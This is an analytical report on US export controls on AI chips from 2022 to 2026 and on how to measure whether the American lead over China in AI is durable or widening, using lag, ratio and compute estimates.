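# A durable and widening national lead in AI as a goal of export policy: whether it is coherent and how to measure it

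## US chip export controls and the goal of staying ahead

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and many of the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export rules, has revised the restrictions repeatedly, most recently in November 2026. The general name for this policy is hardware denial, which means keeping advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines, or remote use of the chips from a rival.

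Officials have defended the chip controls on more than one ground. When the first rules came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). A few weeks earlier, the White House had given a broader reason, that the United States should be as far ahead as possible. The two reasons call for different tests of success. A military aim could be met by keeping certain chips out of certain laboratories, whereas measuring a lead requires comparing two countries whose capabilities are both changing.

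### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add many thousands of numbers at once. Most such chips descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and both training and running the model consist mostly of multiplying by them. Compute is the computing power used for this work, and it comes mostly from specialised chips.

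Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters using a very large amount of text and other data. By 2025, leading developers had reached training runs of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, but in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and 30,000 of them, connected so they can exchange results constantly, would need a little over three months.

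Answering a request with a finished model takes far less computation than training the model, but a developer with many customers has to answer many requests at once, and a model that works on one task for hours occupies chips throughout. Training now also involves running the model a good deal, because developers let it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. A country short of chips therefore has to choose between training models and using them.

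AI hardware pairs a processor, or logic chip, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from idling. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that American controls dealt mainly with logic chips until late 2024.

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips or the memory and tools they require. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the world market but don't manufacture them. Nearly all of their advanced processors are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and a few American and Japanese companies supply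 most of the other tools. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and the foundry SMIC manufactures chips without ASML's best machines.

Much of this industry lies outside the United States, and the bureau applies American rules to it through the foreign direct product rule. The bureau uses this rule to claim jurisdiction over goods made entirely abroad if their makers relied on American software, technology or equipment, as nearly all advanced chipmakers do.

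### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The United States used to take a "sliding scale" approach to technology exports. It tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and was willing to sell more advanced technology as its own improved. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference in Washington that this was no longer enough. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

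For example, suppose that the best chip doubles in performance every two years, and that a buyer can get only the chips the seller's government permits. If the government always permits sales of chips two generations behind the best, the buyer's chips stay at a quarter of the best chip's performance, four years behind. If the government freezes the permitted level, that fraction falls to an eighth after two years and a sixteenth after four. Sullivan's formula supports the second policy and does not specify how large a lead would be enough for the United States.

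Export controls were only one part of the speech. *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from CSIS, a Washington research institute, counted four pillars of policy in it, including investment in science and the training of technical talent. Sullivan described the subsidies for American chip factories and research as bigger than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. A lead can grow because the leader speeds up, and the administration was trying to achieve that too, which makes it harder to determine later what the controls achieved.

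Sullivan's sentence about the lead referred to chips, and the goal expanded to AI gradually. In October 2024 he told the National Defense University that advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips". Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) presented the speech as a plan for maintaining the American lead in AI. By January 2025 AI leadership was the stated goal. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accused countries of concern of seeking to undermine that leadership, and added a second goal, that "the world's AI runs on American rails". These goals conflict, since protecting the lead is a reason to withhold chips and spreading American technology is a reason to sell them widely.

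The Trump administration dropped many of its predecessor's chip export rules but kept the goal of staying ahead in AI. In announcements on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page, it refers to staying at the forefront of AI and to global dominance in it. (The bureau now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.) A lead in chips does not by itself create a lead in AI, because the chips have to be turned into compute, the compute has to produce better models, and people have to use those models. A rival may narrow the gap at any of these steps.

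### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules required a licence for chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The measure of processing performance, now called total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with a limit of 4,800. Because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, Nvidia could design versions for China that kept the same processing performance but had slower connections.

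A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the connection test, kept the performance limit, and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. The revision also extended the licence requirement to about forty countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The bureau would review applications for China with a presumption of denial and those for most of the other destinations with a presumption of approval.

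In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a package of controls whose stated purpose was to impair China's own chipmaking, for weapons and for AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, so the rules now covered both products that Sullivan had named. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-built chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, and the bureau told exporters to presume that all such machines do.

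The Biden administration's last rules, issued in January 2025, were the most ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It would also have controlled AI models directly for the first time, by restricting exports of the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. A companion rule required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had grounds to think otherwise. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would stifle innovation and offend dozens of friendly governments.

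Trade diplomacy has also shaped the controls. In September 2025 the bureau extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. In November, after negotiations with China, it suspended the measure for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and by then it was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the rule that followed in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the old one of 4,800,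 and AMD's competing MI325X falls just below it.

Under the licences, buyers must screen their own customers, independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of the quantity that goes to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This cap comes close to writing a numerical lead into law, though only for one class of chip. On the whole, the policy looks more like the old sliding scale than Sullivan's replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology".

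According to congressional data reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), the bureau approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. But China's government restricted imports to favour domestic chips, and some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for its permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but it gave no reason.

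### The rule on overseas rental

A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent remote access to them, using a network to run its work in someone else's data centre, often in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the controls tightened, with much of the demand coming from Chinese customers who could no longer buy them. The practice appeared to be legal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

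Congress tried to settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, by a vote of 369 to 22. It had not become law by mid-November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on its existing authority. The bureau issued an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), a type that takes effect before the public has commented, and it came into force on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

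The rule has three main parts. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. The training run described above would take more than ten years on that many chips, so the threshold is far below what training a leading model needs. Networked sites count as one data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter that cannot find out who a data centre's customers are must assume they include the companies the rule covers, and that chips used only to rank or recommend products and content are exempt. The bureau will judge licence applications case by case rather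 than reject them all.

The second part concerns smuggling and resale. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. The bureau sees a higher risk of diversion in these countries. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also require licences, except for approved buyers. The third part tightens the foundry rule of January 2025. A foundry abroad needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless their designer is on an approved list or based in a trusted country. Designers in Israel, for example, do not automatically qualify.

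The rule's legal basis is less certain than its scope. The bureau maintains that its 2023 wording, which covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, always applied to data centres that rented most of their capacity to such a company. It has invited past violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

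The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The export controls the United States now uses to pursue a lead in AI apply almost entirely to hardware. As of 5 December 2026, the bureau's news page listed no later chip rule, and the rules in force were as follows.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip limits of October 2022 and October 2023 | In force; presumption of denial for China, except for H200-class chips |
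| Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | In force; stricter since November 2026 |
| Blacklisting of majority-owned affiliates, September 2025 | Suspension due to end 10 November 2026 |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips, January 2026 | In force; Nvidia no longer shipping |
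| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; not law as of mid-November |
| Rule on rental, high-risk countries and foundries, November 2026 | In force; comments open to 19 January 2027; data centres with existing Chinese customers above the threshold need a licence by mid-February |

After four years of rules, the United States has an elaborate system of export controls but has barely defined the goal they serve. Nobody can say whether the policy is working without first deciding what would count as a durable or widening lead in AI. The next question is how to measure one, since comparisons of chips, models and actual use may give different results. If the measurements do show a lead, analysts would still need to determine whether denying China hardware produced it or whether the United States would have been about as far ahead anyway.

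## What "durable" and "widening" mean in numbers

Analysts can measure a lead in AI as a difference, a ratio or a length of time. These measures often move in different directions, so readers can check a claim that the American lead is widening only if they know which measure it refers to.

### One history in three units

Suppose that a leader's capability has been doubling every year and, after year 2, starts to quadruple every year. A follower always has half the leader's capability. In arbitrary units, their history looks like this:

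| Year | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 12 months |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 2 | 12 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 2 | 6 months |
| 4 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2 | 6 months |

The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In year 4 the follower has 3,200 units, which the leader passed six months earlier. Over the four years the lead has widened as a difference, held steady as a ratio and narrowed as a lag.

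A short formula connects the ratio and the lag. If capability grows by a factor g each year and the follower is L years behind, then the leader has had L years of growth since it stood where the follower stands now. The ratio between them is therefore g^L, and taking logarithms gives:

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(g)

A ratio of 2 means a lag of one year when capability doubles annually, and of half a year when it quadruples. The difference between the two sides equals the leader's level multiplied by (1 − 1/g^L), where g is the annual growth factor and L is the lag in years. If g and L stay constant, the difference grows without limit as the leader's level rises. A growing difference is therefore no evidence that a policy is working, since it would appear even if the follower's lag never increased.

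The earlier example of chip sales fits the formula. Under the old sliding scale, the ratio stays at 4 and the lag at four years. Under a freeze, each year the lag grows by one year and the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.41, so the lead widens by both measures.

Economists have argued over these units before. Sicherl (1997), in *A Novel Methodology for Comparisons in Time and Space*, measured income gaps between European regions in years as well as in money. On a graph with time along the bottom, a difference or ratio compares two lines vertically, while a lag compares them horizontally, at a given level of the variable. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, defined "time distance" as this horizontal comparison. The 1997 paper argued that it matters "how fast and not only how much faster" poorer regions grow. This is because,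 under the formula, the lag gets shorter if every region's growth speeds up and the ratio stays the same. In a study of regions in the former Yugoslavia, Sicherl found that the two kinds of measurement can lead to very different policy conclusions, and recommended using both.

Ratios also require a meaningful zero. Compute has one, because a country with no chips has no compute, but most scores for AI models do not. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. A percentage like 2.7% depends on where the scale begins.

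A lead expressed as a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In data from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 157.3, a gap of 3% of Fable's score. If the scale started at the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the same gap would be 14%. Measuring the gap in points or months avoids this problem.

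### Why eight points can be four months

When an index rises by a steady number of points a year, the lag in years is the gap in points divided by that number. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equalled 3.5 points at the old pace and equals about 8 at the new one. A follower that stayed seven months behind would seem to have fallen much further back if the gap were measured in points.

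By the same arithmetic, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months. But in May 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and reported an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months.

The discrepancy comes mostly from what Epoch counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Because benchmark results are noisy, Epoch bootstrapped the index, recalculating it on repeated random samples of the results. If the open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treated the open model as having plausibly caught up. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher best estimate would raise the average lag from four months to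 six. The 8-point figure is the average difference between the best scores on each day, with no allowance for noise.

For example, on 28 May, the last day of that period, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best closed one was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, a little over six months earlier. That is close to the seven months the trend implies, and a straight line won't exactly match irregular release dates.

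Under Epoch's 5% rule, the reported lag depends on the quality of the data. When scores are less certain, an open model will beat a newer rival by chance more often, so the lag will seem shorter. Four months is therefore best read as the shortest lag that the evidence does not rule out. It also doesn't make sense to divide the 8 points by the four months, which would imply that the frontier was advancing by 24 points a year. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI, in October 2025, gave 7 points and three months, which would imply 28 points a year.

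Scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index. Between the May and September data, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them grew from about 8 points to about 11, although neither model had changed.

For its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI used another rule, which counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The longest gap ran from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Most of the difference between this seven-month average and the four months of early 2026 comes from the more lenient rule behind the four-month figure, so the two figures don't show that China has nearly halved its lag. They look comparable because nearly all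 leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

### A model of catching up

So far the follower's lag has been an assumption. In practice it depends on how fast capability passes from leading developers to followers, a process called spillover. Nelson and Phelps (1966) give a simple model of it in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why better-educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner, and they compared the best technology known at any time with the technology in use.

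Nelson and Phelps began with a fixed lag, but found it unreasonable to suppose that the lag had nothing to do with how much people stood to gain from the techniques they had not yet adopted. In the version they thought more realistic, the follower improves faster the further behind it is. Applied to two countries, with the leader's level written as T and the follower's as A, it becomes:

follower's improvement per year = φ × (T − A)

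The leader's level grows at a rate λ (lambda), and the follower closes the gap at a catch-up rate φ (phi). Both rates are continuous, like interest compounded at every instant. With λ = 1, the leader's level grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a year. With φ = 1, the follower would close 63% of the gap in a year if the leader's level stayed constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate, φ × (T/A − 1). A follower that is far behind grows faster than the leader, and the ratio T/A falls. As it falls, the follower slows down. A follower that is very close grows more slowly than the leader, and the ratio rises. Either way, the ratio settles where the two grow at the same rate, which happens when φ × (ratio − 1) = λ. Hence:

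ratio = 1 + λ/φ

lag in years = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ

| Case | λ | φ | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8.3 months |
| Leader grows twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6.6 months |
| Follower catches up half as fast | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 13.2 months |

Doubling the leader's growth rate (λ) or halving the follower's catch-up rate (φ) raises the ratio from 2 to 3, but the first shortens the lag and the second lengthens it. A faster leader gains more each month, so even the larger ratio amounts to fewer months. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the leader sped up or the follower slowed down. Subsidies for American research and chip factories act mainly on λ, while export controls are meant to act on φ. The Biden administration pursued both, so even if both had fully succeeded, China could have ended up fewer months behind than before.

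The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any country. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and two of their assumptions fit AI badly. The follower in the model only absorbs what the leader knows, so it can never overtake the leader, whereas Chinese developers also invent things. The leader's growth is also set outside the model, so it doesn't respond to sales, spending or competition.

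Even so, the model shows what a one-time tightening of controls might do. Suppose the ratio has settled at 2 and the catch-up rate suddenly halves. The ratio rises to 2.4 after six months, 2.7 after a year and 2.9 after two years, then levels off at 3. The lead stops widening even though the policy is still in force and working as intended. An analyst who looked only at the third year would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the controls had failed.

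### When a lead widens by itself

In that model, no lead keeps widening without further changes in policy or circumstances. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on economic growth after the arrival of human-level AI, explains when a lead could do so. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. But if an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger economy grows faster, and the ratio between them increases even if nothing else changes. One way this could happen in AI is through recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

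For example, suppose that the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and that each one's growth rate is 10% a year for every unit it has. The leader begins by growing at 20% a year and the follower at 10%. After two and a half years the leader has reached 4 and the follower 1.33, a ratio of 3. After four years they have reached 10 and 1.67, a ratio of 6. (In the fifth year the leader's level becomes infinite, so the equation can't hold for long.)

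In this example the lag stays at five years. If the leader followed the same rule before the start, the follower is always where the leader was exactly five years earlier. The lag is also constant for any two countries that follow the same growth rule and learn nothing from each other, because the follower repeats the leader's history after a delay. With a constant lag, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's stays constant under exponential growth and rises under accelerating growth.

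So a change in the lag is a sign that the two countries face different conditions, or that their conditions have changed. Spillover shortens the follower's delay, and hardware denial is meant to lengthen it. Accelerating growth could raise the ratio even if policy had no effect.

Spillover is also the objection that Forethought takes most seriously. Followers can copy techniques that the leader had to discover, and the essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. Much depends on how copying works. In a variant of the catch-up model that some economists use, a follower that is too far behind struggles to absorb the leader's techniques, so its growth rate can never exceed φ. A leader growing faster than φ then pulls away permanently, even if its growth doesn't accelerate.

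*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies with gaps in technology, AI deployment and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, the results fell into two groups. In one, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead. In the other, feedback was strong enough to turn even a modest lead into dominance. Dominance did not require self-improving AI, because deployment could also produce data for improving the technology, and profits could pay for more hardware. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that countries can deploy it reliably, so the simulations don't show how likely either outcome is. They do suggest tracking how fast deployment and hardware investment are growing, as well as the size of the gap between the two sides.

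### Looking back and looking forward

The lags above are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shows how much the two gaps can differ.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. American officials and companies had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and in April the US government's AI testing centre had put a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months back. On several benchmarks, however, Kimi K3 matched or beat American models that were only weeks old. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the gap in several ways:

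| Direction | Index and method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward | ECI, national trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Backward | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Backward | Artificial Analysis index, national trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Forward | ECI, Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 months |
| Forward | ECI, trend of Z.ai, another Chinese developer | 8.8 months |
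| Forward | ECI, trend of the best Chinese models | 11 months |

The estimates based on the nearest models are ranges because companies release models at intervals, and a follower's score almost never equals that of an earlier frontier model. Kimi K3's ECI score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Trend lines smooth out this unevenness but are slow to show a real change of pace.

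The score of 155.5 that scaling01 used for Kimi K3 was preliminary. Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 falls between the same two models, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months still stands. But Epoch's 90% range for the score is 154.7 to 159.7. The American frontier passed 154.7 about seven months before Kimi K3 appeared, and 159.7 less than three months before. Uncertainty about Kimi K3's score therefore affects the estimate more than the choice between the two neighbouring models does.

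The forward-looking estimates forecast when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. They rely on an estimated ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. If the best Chinese models stay on their trend, they will reach that score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch. If Moonshot's models stay on their own faster trend, they will reach it on 23 December 2026. Neither date had arrived by early December 2026, so the forecasts were still untested.

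These forward-looking gaps start from the American launch, not from the release of Kimi K3. Measured from 16 July, when people were asking whether China had caught up, the remaining wait was five to eight months. The figures of roughly nine to eleven months are predictions of the backward-looking gap on the day a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of that model since 24 February, and counting from that date would add about six weeks to the gap.

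Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. On that evidence, Kimi K3 was about as good as expected for a Chinese model released in July 2026, and not a sign that the gap was closing. The lag also varied by subject. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks. An average lag across all subjects would therefore be of little use to a country worried about cyberattacks.

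### Working definitions

A lead widens over a period if the lag in months grows by more than the margin of error. The lags at the start and end have to be measured with the same index, recalculated at the same time, and the same rule for what counts as catching up. Analysts should also report the gap in points, or the ratio if the scale has a true zero. If that figure and the lag lead to different conclusions, anyone who claims the lead is widening has to say which unit they are using.

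Durability is harder to establish, because it concerns what would happen if circumstances changed. A lead is durable if it would stay above a stated size over a given period despite given shocks. Calling a lead durable without specifying the shocks and the size adds little to saying that it exists today.

The rows below show how much the choice of shock matters in the catch-up model. Each row starts, as before, from a ratio of 2 and a lag of 8.3 months.

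| Shock | After one year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Follower copies the leader's best system once and draws level | Ratio 1.8, lag 6.8 months | Ratio 2, lag 8.3 months |
| Catch-up rate doubles permanently | Ratio 1.5, lag 5.0 months | Ratio 1.5, lag 4.9 months |
| Leader stops improving | Ratio 1.2, lag 14.4 months | Ratio approaches 1, lag keeps growing |

The lead survives a single theft, which gives the follower the leader's system but not the ability to keep up with later advances, but it does not survive a lasting improvement in the follower's ability to learn. When the leader stops improving, the ratio shows the follower catching up while the backward-looking lag grows. After a year the follower has 82% of the leader's capability, up from half, but the leader first reached that level more than fourteen months earlier, so a lag in months should never be reported alone.

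A widening lead need not be durable. If export controls had halved the catch-up rate and the ratio had risen to 3, removing the controls would bring the ratio back to 2.1 within a year. Such a reversal is plausible, since the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and relaxed the chip limits for China in January 2026. Similarly, the lead created by the frozen chip limit described earlier widens only until the buyer finds another supplier or learns to make chips better than the permitted ones.

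A lead can also be durable without steadily widening, as the American lead over China seems to have been. In the data Epoch AI used to compare the two countries, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and the Chinese lag varied between four and fourteen months. These data are evidence only of how the lead held up under the shocks of those years, which did not include the loss of Taiwan's chip factories or a long pause in American AI development.

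## Measuring the gap in computing power

Neither the United States nor China publishes a count of its AI chips, so every compute ratio (one side's compute divided by the other's) is an estimate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the United States about three times as many AI chips as China, while 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. These figures could both be right, because the first compares how many chips each country has and the second compares how much computing power each produces.

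To estimate a country's compute, an analyst starts with the chips its companies have bought or made, converts them to a common unit of performance, subtracts those no longer in use, and adds smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The total includes much compute that the leading AI labs cannot use.

### From chips to usable compute

Company accounts are the best evidence for American chips. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending to work out who owns the chips. Huawei's output is much harder to establish. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put China's production at 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put it at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire's forecast *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations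 that December, treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year and expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's chip production in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what Chinese foundries can do alone, because some of the chips contain dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, that TSMC made. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Heim reports that TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, and estimates that they gave China as much computing power as a million H100s.

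Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the average Huawei Ascend chip equals about 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip 3.9. Nvidia also makes four times as many chips, so its output is about 26 times Huawei's, at 23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the ends of Epoch's ranges that most favor Huawei. McGuire also estimated 4% for 2026, but only by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. With one million, the share fell below 3%.

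H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory, networking or software. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Chips generating text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so the gap in bandwidth may be the better guide for that work. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the hardware's speed unused.

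Growth rates also depend on the measure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and connections, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 would depend on further smuggling. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

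Old chips fail or become too expensive to run, so cumulative sales overstate what a country has. The error is small for a stock of chips that grows 2.6-fold a year, because chips installed more than three years ago make up only 6% of today's total. It is probably larger for China, because CSIS's count includes 790,000 chips that Chinese companies bought before the October 2023 rules, about a sixth of the count. A country short of chips has reason to keep old ones running, but outsiders cannot see how many still work.

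Smuggling adds far more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used evidence from both exports and resale in China. For exports, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted allegations that might prove false, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute came from two cases, one about employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. For resale, Epoch multiplied the number of resellers by their likely sales.

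The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close. But Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Estimates of smuggling also leave out graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million of these Nvidia cards, normally sold for gaming and design, to use for AI in 2026. A count of data-centre chips would miss them.

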